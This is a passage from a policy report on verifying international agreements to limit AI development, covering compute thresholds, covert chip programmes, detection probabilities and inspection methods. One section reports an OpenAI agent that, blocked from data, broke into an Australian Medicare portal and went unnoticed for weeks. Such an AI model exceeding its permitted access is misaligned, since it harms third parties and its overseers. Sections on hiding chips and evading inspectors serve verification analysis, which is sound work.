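|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

To keep the same models out of reach, the parties would have to cut the threshold tenfold about every 25 months at the slower rate and every 15 months at the faster one. At the faster rate, the model would fall below even the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations within three years.

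Both estimates come from Epoch AI. The older one, 3x, which CSIS cites, is based on how well models predict text. The newer one, 6x, is based on tests of what models can do, and developers can improve test results with better training data and post-training as well as better architectures.

The answer also depends heavily on which models an analyst compares. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, while V3, released five months later, took one eleventh as many and performed about as well or better. If that were the normal rate of progress, efficiency would rise more than 300-fold a year, which is implausible. More likely, Llama was inefficient for its time. Epoch AI makes a similar point about the smaller Llama 3 70B, which took around twice as much compute as V3 and did much worse because it lacked many of V3's architectural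 improvements. Analysts need many models to estimate a reliable trend. If they compare only two, a state that wants a looser or stricter threshold could find a pair to support it.

Algorithmic progress might also slow under an agreement. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use most of the research compute at the companies Epoch AI studied. A limit on total compute would restrict those experiments, though a limit on the size of a single run would not. Using the older Epoch AI figures, CSIS estimates that growing compute (4.6x a year) and better algorithms (3x) together improve AI 13.8-fold a year. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, AI would still improve 3x a year. Measured in doublings, this is about two-fifths of the earlier pace; the share would be slightly over half if algorithms improved 6x a year instead. The true figure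 would probably be lower because researchers could run fewer experiments.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. Outsiders usually recognise it only when a released model is much better than its compute would suggest. By then the developer may have been using the new method for months.

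### Better answers without a large training run

DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about 5 percent of the chip-hours it had used to make V3. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model answers questions and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers. The main run for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, used 512 chips for a little over eight days. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest problems in a mathematics test rose from about 55 percent to 90 percent.

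At 1.5 kW per chip, that cluster would draw less than a megawatt, far too little for an observer to find it from its cooling equipment. If the chips were as productive as they had been for V3, all the work on R1 after V3 took less than 2 × 10²³ operations. The draft treaty would require approval for a run of that size but would not forbid it. A state that had trained a strong model before signing could therefore keep improving it this way with runs well below the limit, unless the treaty counted all the compute used on the model from the start. Much of this kind of training consists of the model generating answers, so an observer measuring the chips might mistake it for ordinary inference.

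A developer can also get better results from a finished model by letting it use more computation on each question. Brundage, quoted by CSIS, compares this to having an hour of Einstein's time instead of a minute. The only outward sign might be that the developer had fewer chips left for customers. DeepSeek had outages and stopped accepting new users soon after R1's release. It blamed cyberattacks, and CSIS thinks it had too many users for its chips. Someone looking for a sprint could have concluded instead that DeepSeek had moved its chips to internal research.

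### How much of the research AI does

The leading American companies have started to measure how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities.

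Outsiders cannot confirm either claim from public information. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and OpenAI relied on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help. The two companies also measure different things, so nobody can tell from these figures which has automated more. Companies have a reason to exaggerate automation when they are looking for investors, and would have a reason to play it down if they faced a limit on automated research.

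Even an honestly reported percentage is weak evidence of speed. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. METR estimated Anthropic's actual speed-up at 1.9 times and attributed most of it to AI. Either Claude also speeds up much of the work it does not lead, or the percentage is a poor guide to pace. A foreign government would not have METR's access and would have no reason to take the company's word.

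### When the developer does not know

A developer can also be wrong about its own AI without lying. In a June 2026 test, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. When an Australian health institute's site blocked its access to non-public data, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file on the server. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on documents tabled in parliament, the agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

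TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. The company found it while searching the records of billions of agent runs for misbehaviour. OpenAI took another 30 days to notify Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI emailed the notice to a public mailbox for security tips, where Australian staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

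Australia's systems did not detect the intrusion, and the government is investigating why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). So neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew about it for almost eight weeks, although OpenAI had the evidence in its records.

The agent did not break a limit on AI development, but a developer could overlook such a breach in the same way, for example if its agents started unapproved research. If Australia had asked OpenAI in July whether an agent had entered the portal, the company could honestly have said it knew of no such case. A state that relied on its companies' reports could give a false declaration in good faith, and a rival that later found the breach would have trouble telling an honest mistake from deliberate cheating.

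## How large a hidden programme could be, and the chance of finding it

A state that wanted to secretly develop AI faster than an agreement allowed would need chips that nobody else was watching. No such agreement has existed yet, so the best available evidence of how many chips can disappear, and how often anyone notices, comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still supplied Chinese buyers.

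### Chips that escaped export controls

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had probably brought AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

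A smuggled chip leaves a legitimate supply chain outside China and reaches a buyer in China, so Epoch AI made one estimate at each end. For the first, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 and added up the chips that had allegedly gone missing. The total was about 157,000, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of it. In one, American prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case does not name Supermicro itself, as Fortune (2026) reported.

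The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, where the check on its chips resembles the accounting that nuclear inspectors do. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia counted the chips at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or may be somewhere else, and Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number that reached China is zero.

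Epoch AI then corrected for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that a quarter of the diverted chips had been detected, but it considered rates from 10 to 80 percent (60 percent in one of its notes). If every alleged chip had reached China, a detection rate of 10 percent would imply 2.8 million smuggled H100e, and a rate of 80 percent would imply about 350,000. With a discount for allegations that may be wrong, this method gives a median of 530,000.

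The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers in restricted chips by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for the next, with most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After it allowed for buyers who arranged their own smuggling, its median estimate was 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

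Epoch AI assumed the one-in-four detection rate, partly by analogy with tax evasion, where it gives a detection rate of 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where it gives 33 percent. The estimate from dealers, 700,000 H100e, is a rough check. Allegations cover 282,000 H100e, which is 40 percent of that estimate, or less if some of them are false. But the range for dealers is so wide that investigators could have found anywhere from about an eighth of the smuggling to most of it.

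An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100e, which is in line with Epoch AI's figure, but the two estimates are not fully independent. The ChinaTalk estimate started from a CNAS study of smuggling in 2024, and Epoch AI's model of the dealers draws on the same study. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers or their sales, both later estimates would probably be wrong in the same direction.

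Public documents reveal far less than prosecutors and reporters have found. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At the average price of the 56 chips, those shipments would contain about 440 more, for a total of roughly 500, compared with 157,000 in Epoch AI's list of allegations. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

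Detection also tends to come late. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender can expose all of that offender's earlier shipments, which makes smuggling easier to detect than to stop. Prosecutors say that $510 million worth of servers in the Supermicro case reached China in April and May 2025. They announced the arrest the following March, about ten months later, which is enough time for several training runs. Officials knew before the public did, since they had already put a hold on shipments to the alleged front company.

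A covert government programme could be harder to find than these smugglers, because it would have no reason to advertise. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertised and reporters could contact them. But no treaty gave anyone the right to inspect Chinese data centres, and many of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial buildings, where treaty inspectors would find them. Smuggling figures measure how many chips can escape export controls, so they don't directly measure how many a state could hide from inspectors.

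The figures also leave out some chips that Chinese companies control. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) reports that a gap in enforcement let chipmakers sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Nobody knows exactly how many chips these subsidiaries bought, and an agreement that counted only the chips inside each country would miss them.

### The covert programme in Plan A

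The most developed public estimate of what a state could hide under a treaty comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's data centres. The group estimated with 80 percent confidence that, if China began a year before the deal took effect, it could set aside chips amounting to between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute.

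That range assumes that the United States tracks chips as well as the plan requires and that China runs the diversion well. The group also counts the diversion as successful as long as Washington gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation, even if it has good reasons to be suspicious.

The share is so small because most AI chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace many of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the scenario, says the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said about 99 percent of compute is in large data centres that states could declare, according to a summary of a podcast interview with him by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The two figures are similar, but they come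 from the same team, so neither independently confirms the other.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The covert programme in the storyline has about 500,000, or 0.25 percent, toward the low end of the range. Astral Codex Ten's remaining 1.5 percent would be 3 million, six times what the programme has in the storyline. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, roughly its share now, it would have to hide one chip in 40 to reach 500,000 and one in seven to reach 2.8 million.

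Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have already moved 3 percent of the world's chips, more than twice the top of Plan A's range for the share China could hide. Both estimates can be right, because the smugglers had several years, faced weaker controls and did not need to keep the chips hidden after delivery. But the comparison shows how much Plan A's estimate depends on the United States tracking chips better than it does today.

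The scenario's covert programme is small only in relation to the rest of the world. Its 500,000 H100e are fewer than the smugglers' 660,000, and they make up a quarter of one percent of the world's stock because that stock grows about tenfold in three years in the scenario. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, around four times as many as the largest known training run of mid-2025.

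The authors think such a programme would still fall far behind. In the scenario, about half of the world's compute goes to AI research, so the lawful researchers have 200 times as much compute as the hidden ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors calculate that the covert programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A tries to preserve this gap by holding back better algorithms, which a rival could copy, and letting lawful progress come mainly from more chips, since a rival cannot copy a data centre.

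### When a small programme could catch up

The ten-year estimate is very sensitive to algorithmic progress. Suppose the covert programme never gets another chip but learns every new method. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it would take a little under five years for the programme's 500,000 H100e to match what the lawful researchers' 100 million could do at the start of the deal. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, it would take about three years. It would take at least ten years only if efficiency rose by no more than 70 percent a year.

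This calculation is cruder than the paper's model. A cheat that matched the lawful researchers' starting point would still be behind them, because they would have moved on, but it might be able to build the kind of AI that the agreement was supposed to delay. The agreement would therefore have to slow algorithmic research to well below its recent pace, and algorithmic research is the part of AI development that inspectors are worst at measuring.

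New methods are also hard to keep from a covert programme. A developer can lock a model's weights (its parameters) on a few secure servers, but RAND explains that algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Under Plan A, nobody would need to steal them, because developers would have to publish their research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, imagines researchers making a breakthrough in continual learning, where a model keeps learning after its release. In this scenario, companies around the world notice at once, and any covert programme gets the method without having to develop it.

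One reader who responded to the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict publication instead, so that only researchers with security clearances would learn about advanced methods, and to station Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader objected that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. Restricting publication would keep such an algorithm from criminals and small states for longer, but it would do much less to stop secret use by the United States and China, the two countries best able to run a large covert programme.

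A state could also begin hiding chips more than a year before a deal. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stockpiled restricted chip components, including high-bandwidth memory, before export controls took effect. But a state that stockpiled early would have to keep valuable chips away from its own companies while newer chips made them obsolete. If all 660,000 smuggled H100e were still working and hidden at the start of 2029, they would make up 0.33 percent of the scenario's total. That is more than the storyline's covert programme has, but well inside the authors' range.

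A head start in knowledge may be worth more than the hidden chips themselves. When a deal took effect, the state could secretly keep a copy of its best model at almost no cost. If that model could already do much of the work of AI research, the state could use its hidden chips to do research as well as to train models. This is a reason to sign an agreement early, before AI does most of the research. As models improve, an estimate of how many chips a state could hide also becomes a poorer measure of the danger.

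The lawful limit matters as much as the number of hidden chips. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, which forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, 500,000 H100e could do the work of the largest lawful run in about 83 minutes. Those chips would put a cheat far ahead of everyone under that treaty, but would give it 1/200 of the lawful researchers' compute in Plan A. A near-total halt therefore requires inspectors to find much smaller programmes. Plan A avoids that requirement by letting lawful compute grow, but if the agreement collapsed, the race would resume with many more chips than before.

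### Training spread over many small sites

A state could avoid building one conspicuous data centre by spreading its chips over many small sites linked by ordinary internet connections. Each site would train on different data, and the sites would combine their results. This is less efficient than using a single cluster, where chips exchange data much faster.

The draft treaty requires states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and forbids linking unregistered clusters to train a model together. But an inspector who found one site below the limit might have no way of knowing that it was part of a network, and its owner could deny it. MIRI, the research institute that wrote the draft, acknowledges in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the first version did not deal with this problem well enough.

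MIRI built a simulator to estimate how well such a network could train a model, then added a limit on the chips' total memory to the treaty's definition of a cluster. It calculated that this change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Nobody has trained a model this way at that scale, so the simulator extrapolates from much smaller experiments. Its result is a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect but is less reliable about its size.

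Spreading the chips out also makes it harder to keep the people involved quiet. At 16 H100s per site, 500,000 would need more than 31,000 sites. Each site would need technicians to set up and maintain the equipment, and MIRI argues that a state could never be sure that no technician would talk. If 1,000 people knew enough to expose the programme and each had a 0.5 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 99 percent. With 50 such people, it would be 22 percent.

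Those percentages assume that each person decides independently, which is optimistic in a country where everyone faces the same punishment for talking. Many technicians also might not know what the equipment was for. MIRI's argument is still strong for a programme of this size, but much weaker for one that needs a few hundred chips, because that would involve few sites and people. Whether such a small programme could do anything dangerous depends mostly on algorithms.

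### Adding up several weak chances

A single source of information is unlikely to reveal a well-run covert programme, so verification proposals usually combine several. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers. Adding layers greatly improves the chance of detection if they fail for different reasons, but does very little if they all fail for the same one.

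Suppose an observer has four channels (defectors, procurement records, intercepted communications and satellite images), each with a 30 percent chance of exposing the programme. Nobody has measured the real chances, so this number is only for illustration. If the channels are independent, the chance that all four miss the programme is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, so the observer has a 76 percent chance of finding it. If the channels always fail together, the chance of finding it is still 30 percent.

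The truth probably lies in between, because some programmes are better hidden than others. In every row of the table, each channel still finds 30 percent of programmes on average.

| How the four channels are related | Chance that at least one finds the programme |
|---|---|
| Independent | 76% |
| Half of programmes are well hidden (10% per channel), half badly hidden (50%) | 64% |
| Half of programmes are invisible to every channel (0%), half easier to find (60%) | 49% |
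| All four succeed or fail together | 30% |

An observer who assumed that the detection channels were independent could put the chance of missing a programme at one in four when it was really one in two. Adding channels also produces more false alarms, which cause problems of their own.

### Which channels fail together

A small programme is harder to find through all four channels because it buys fewer chips, employs fewer people, sends fewer messages and needs fewer buildings. Good secrecy has a similar effect, since a security service that keeps its staff from talking to foreigners will probably also restrict what they say on the phone.

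Procurement and intercepted communications overlap the most. An order for chips may leave a shipping record, a payment and a series of messages, and an observer could find the programme through any of them. American authorities have also secretly tracked shipments of AI hardware to see whether they ended up in China (Nusca, 2025, *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up in China*). If the state took the chips from its own factories, there would be no foreign order or shipment to trace, but intercepted messages within the programme might still reveal it.

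Detection by satellite depends on different things from the other channels, because a building gives off heat even if its staff keep the programme secret. At the power use of the sites described earlier, 500,000 H100e would draw between about 550 MW and 1.4 GW, depending on whose chips they were. A single site drawing that much would be among the largest AI data centres in the world, but the same demand spread across China would be less than 0.2 percent of the country's average electrical load.

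As with secret nuclear sites, however, analysts usually look for a particular data centre only after a tip. If images can only confirm a tip, they make an accusation more convincing but do not improve the chance of finding the programme. Excluding images for that reason, and counting procurement and intercepts as one channel, reduces the four channels to two. If each has an independent 30 percent chance of finding the programme, the combined chance is 51 percent.

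Defectors are probably the most independent channel. They can expose a programme that buys nothing abroad and has no visible building, and they can explain what the chips are for, which the other channels often cannot. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important because, although it will make technical collection cheap, it will also flood observers with disinformation and noise. If that is right, images, records and intercepts could all become less reliable at the same time. But nobody can control when a defector will come forward. The scientist who revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme defected 17 years after his country signed the treaty banning such weapons.

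### How the chance grows with time

A covert programme has to stay hidden every year, so even a modest annual chance of detection becomes large over time. At 40 percent a year, an observer has a 64 percent chance of finding the programme within two years, 92 percent within five and more than 99 percent within ten. If the programme did need over a decade to succeed, the observer would almost certainly find it first.

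But these figures assume that the chance of discovery stays at 40 percent each year, and it probably would not. Suppose half of all covert programmes are badly hidden, with a 70 percent chance of discovery each year, and half are well hidden, with a 10 percent chance. The average in the first year is still 40 percent. By the end of that year, observers have found most of the badly hidden programmes, and three-quarters of those that remain are well hidden, so the average chance in the second year drops to 25 percent.

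| Years since the programme began | Found, if every programme has a 40% yearly chance | Found, if half have 70% and half have 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 55% |
| 5 | 92% | 70% |
| 10 | 99% | 83% |

New methods of observation, a change of government or a falling-out among the programme's leaders could raise the chance of detection in later years. But a government should not treat each year without a detection as if the rival had passed a new, independent test with a 40 percent chance of exposing a hidden programme.

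### Confidence and doubt

The AI Futures Project is more confident that a covert programme would be slow than that anyone would find it, though it thinks discovery very likely for a programme as large as the one in its scenario. In that scenario, it becomes very confident that no covert programme exists only by 2040. That confidence depends on better technology, including lie detectors and ways to check AI work without exposing it, neither of which is available today in the form the scenario needs. MIRI is more confident about detecting training spread over many sites, and calls it highly unlikely that a cheat could keep such an operation secret. Both organisations want an agreement, which may make them more hopeful about checking it, but both have also published the weaknesses they found in their own plans.

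Chip smuggling cases give some reason to think a hidden programme would be found. Investigators have identified schemes involving tens of thousands of chips, even without treaty inspections. But the schemes had often run for months or years before investigators found them, and nobody knows how many others remain undiscovered.

The most serious doubt is how long chips will remain a good measure of danger. One reader of Plan A expects researchers to find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which limits on giant data centres would not help. Plan A expects most progress to keep requiring a lot of compute. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once a few scattered supercomputers are enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement between states that distrust each other could work, because anyone might be hiding them. Both sides expect detection to get harder and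 disagree mainly about whether that will take years or decades.

That disagreement affects how worried a government should be about the same hidden chips. Under the mixed assumptions above, a cheating country that needed ten years would have a 17 percent chance of going undetected for that long. A country that needed two years would have a 45 percent chance, or 81 percent if its programme was one of the well-hidden ones.

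## What inspectors could check without taking secrets

Satellites can find a data centre and indicate the largest model it could have trained, but they can't show what its chips calculated. To check that, a government would have to let a rival's inspectors or instruments inside. Even a government that was complying with the agreement might refuse, because the inspectors would learn more than whether it was complying.

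### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse unrestricted inspections because of a transparency-security trade-off, in which the access that shows compliance also shows weaknesses a rival could exploit. They point out that such inspections could remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for the lack of arms control.

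Their model has a host, which might arm in secret, and an inspecting state, which wants to prevent this.

1. Without a deal, the host arms, and the inspecting state may respond with an arms race or a war. Both waste resources that a deal would save.
2. In a deal, the inspecting state offers the host better terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it detects cheating.
3. The host keeps the deal only if detection is likely enough. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.
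4. If the inspecting state's own intelligence is too weak, the host has to grant access. Access makes detection more likely, but it may also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict.
5. If those prospects improve too much, the inspecting state gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The security requirement is that access stays below this point.
6. A deal is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements.

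Here is an invented example of how this can fail. Suppose the benefits in dispute are worth 10 to the two states together. In an arms race, the inspecting state ends up with 5.5 and the host with 3, so 1.5 is lost. A host that armed successfully would get 8. Each secret attempt to arm reduces the host's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20 percent chance of success, and both states value the next round at 90 percent of the present one.

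An attempt then has an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 3) − 0.1, or 0.8. The host loses the 1.5 that the deal saves if its new weapons become known or if inspectors catch a failed attempt. If τ is the chance that inspectors catch a failed attempt, the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 1.5, which equals the gain when τ is about 49 percent.

The security requirement sets an upper limit. The host could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which would be worth 3.5 to it, so the deal can offer the inspecting state at most 6.5. The inspecting state could break the deal by seizing everything in dispute this round, worth 1, and starting a conflict in the next round using what its inspectors had seen. If that conflict is worth W to it, breaking the deal is worth 1 + 0.9W, so the deal survives only while W is below about 6.1.

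If each ten-point increase in the chance of detection adds 0.05 to W, certain detection raises W only from 5.5 to 6, which is within the limit, so a deal is possible. If each ten-point increase adds 0.2, W passes the limit when the chance of detection is only about 31 percent. The host would still want to cheat at that level, and more access would push W further past the limit, so no amount of access works.

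In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether the host is cheating, however strong the temptation to cheat. An inspection method that leaks less information can therefore help an agreement as much as one that detects more cheating.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several real negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they might reveal how weak it was, and the great powers managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that the programmes were continuing. They had almost no direct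 evidence, but this did not reassure them because Iraq had hidden such work before. Iraq probably had another motive for obstructing inspections, since American investigators later reported that Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

### A data centre with three tenants

How much an inspection reveals depends on what other secrets are kept at the same site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material, which inspectors could check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which could require them to enter many military bases. AI resembles the second, harder case because, as Vaynman and Volpe argue, its civilian and military uses look alike and share the same systems.

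A hypothetical data centre has 100,000 H100s. Chatbot customers use 60,000, an AI developer trains models on 25,000, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies use 15,000. An agreement requires the host to declare every training run above 10²⁴ operations.

Inspectors care mainly about the developer's chips, but they need to account for all 100,000. If they exempted the military's 15,000, those chips could complete a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, fifteen times the threshold. But an inspector who examined everything would see customers' conversations, the developer's algorithms and model weights, and the times when the military was busiest. Daley adds that a rival could learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

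The host could move the military work to a separate building. Inspections of the shared site would then reveal less, but the inspecting state would have to check the new building too or accept it as a possible hiding place.

The trade-off may also differ between the United States and China. By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, inspections are less risky for a state that has a free press and whose sites belong to civilian companies, because outsiders already know a lot about those sites. American data centres fit this description better than Chinese ones. But American developers have better models, so they have more to lose if an inspection leaks how those models work.

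### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues start with the host's declarations of its large clusters and what they do. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

1. The declared work took place as described.
2. That work followed the rules, for example because the model passed a required test.
3. The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. The host has no large clusters that it did not declare.

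A country that wanted to cheat would pick whichever of these is easiest to get around. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a violation of any of the first three but only a 40 percent chance with the fourth, they would have about a 40 percent chance of catching a well-planned violation. Better checks on declared clusters therefore add little if undeclared sites remain easy to hide.

Baker and colleagues' proposals cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence. Their methods suit an agreement that governs very large projects better than one that stops nearly all AI development.

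### Six layers of evidence

Wasil and colleagues group verification methods by whether they need the inspected state's permission, and put methods built into the hardware in a separate group. Baker and colleagues arrange their six layers by where the evidence comes from. Each layer could in principle help establish all four points above, so the others would still work if one failed.

| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness |
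|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | A signed record of what each chip ran | Attackers may break the features, and a rival may have made the chips |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between machines fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Whether the chips did more work than the host declared | They measure computing only roughly |
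| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Any violation, without the host's help | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

Features inside the chips would give inspectors the most direct evidence of what the chips are doing, because every other layer relies on inference from outside. Some already exist. The UK AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests without exposing confidential information. But such features have often failed against attackers with far fewer resources than a state. Researchers led by a graduate student broke one of Intel's security features in 2020, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities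 in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon once the chip is made. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. The world now has several times as much AI compute as those chips provide.

Taps and sensors avoid this problem because states can add them to existing chips. Engineers can also design them purely for security, while chip designers have to balance security against speed. But their measurements are imprecise. An AI chip may run at anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its peak speed, depending on the work, and no simple formula converts its power use into a number of useful operations.

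The layers that rely on people need the least new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, so many people could reveal a violation. In a formal programme, employees would meet inspectors regularly in person and could see some of what their employer had declared. Inspectors would ask only agreed questions so that staff did not give away trade secrets. These layers will weaken if AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will know what is going on. *AI 2040: Plan A* counts on better lie detectors, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

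Some of the six layers could fail together, as could the channels for finding a covert programme, although Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent. Good secrecy among staff would weaken every layer that relies on people, and taps and sensors would both depend on guards and on trustworthy computers to analyse their readings. Several layers are still worth having, because a violation that the taps miss may need engineers, and one of them may reveal it.

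### Following one training run

Suppose the AI developer rents more of the site and declares a 29-day training run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues explain how inspectors could check the training itself. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya at MIRI, describes equipment that could do this without revealing secrets to a rival.

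Inspectors first count the chips by checking a random sample of serial numbers, then install cameras to make sure nobody moves them. Scher and Thiergart think countries could begin this part immediately, since it needs access but no new technology.

Next, the inspectors make sure that data can enter or leave the cluster only through cables fitted with network taps. If the chips are running a finished model for customers, each closed-off group could be as small as a few hundred chips. During training, all the chips exchange data constantly, so the boundary may have to enclose all 10,000. Otherwise, the taps would have to read the much faster connections between smaller groups.

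Each tap converts the passing data into hashes, short strings that identify the data without revealing it. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The developer keeps the data, along with its code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. It also gives the inspectors hashes of the checkpoints.

The inspectors then choose parts of the run at random, so the developer could not have predicted them when it handed over the hashes. The developer brings the records for those parts into a sealed facility inside its own data centre. Computers there check whether the records match the hashes, then repeat the training from one checkpoint and compare the result with the next. If everything matches, the inspecting state learns little more than that the sample passed.

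As with a search for missing chips, a few hundred random checks can be enough, whatever the size of the run. If 1 percent of the run's segments were false, 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 percent were false, inspectors would need 3,000 checks for the same chance. These figures assume that checking a false segment always reveals that it is false.

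However, the time needed to repeat a sample of segments depends heavily on how long each segment is. If the developer saved 2,000 checkpoints, each segment would represent about 21 minutes of work by 10,000 chips, and a facility with 200 H100s would need about seven months to repeat 300 of them. If the developer saved 100,000 checkpoints, the same facility could repeat 300 segments in a little over four days. But a checkpoint of a large model can take up several terabytes, so the developer would have to store hundreds of petabytes or recreate missing checkpoints on demand.

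Random samples also miss some kinds of deception. A developer might join records from different runs, which would leave errors only at the joins, or supply misleading data or code. Baker and colleagues list further tests for such cases, including proof that the developer chose the model's starting values and the order of its data at random. They note that researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and that someone may still invent a new deception.

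Even an honest account of the declared run would not show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors have to add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. Suppose the developer claimed its chips had averaged 35 percent of peak speed when they had averaged 40 percent. The declared run would appear to need 33 days instead of 29, and the developer could use the four spare days for another 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the threshold for declaration. Repeating samples helps here too, because it shows how fast the developer's code should run.

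### What a commitment proves

A hash function converts a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a large, unpredictable file from its hash or to find a second file with the same hash. A developer can make a cryptographic commitment by giving inspectors a file's hash, which ties the developer to that version of the file without revealing it.

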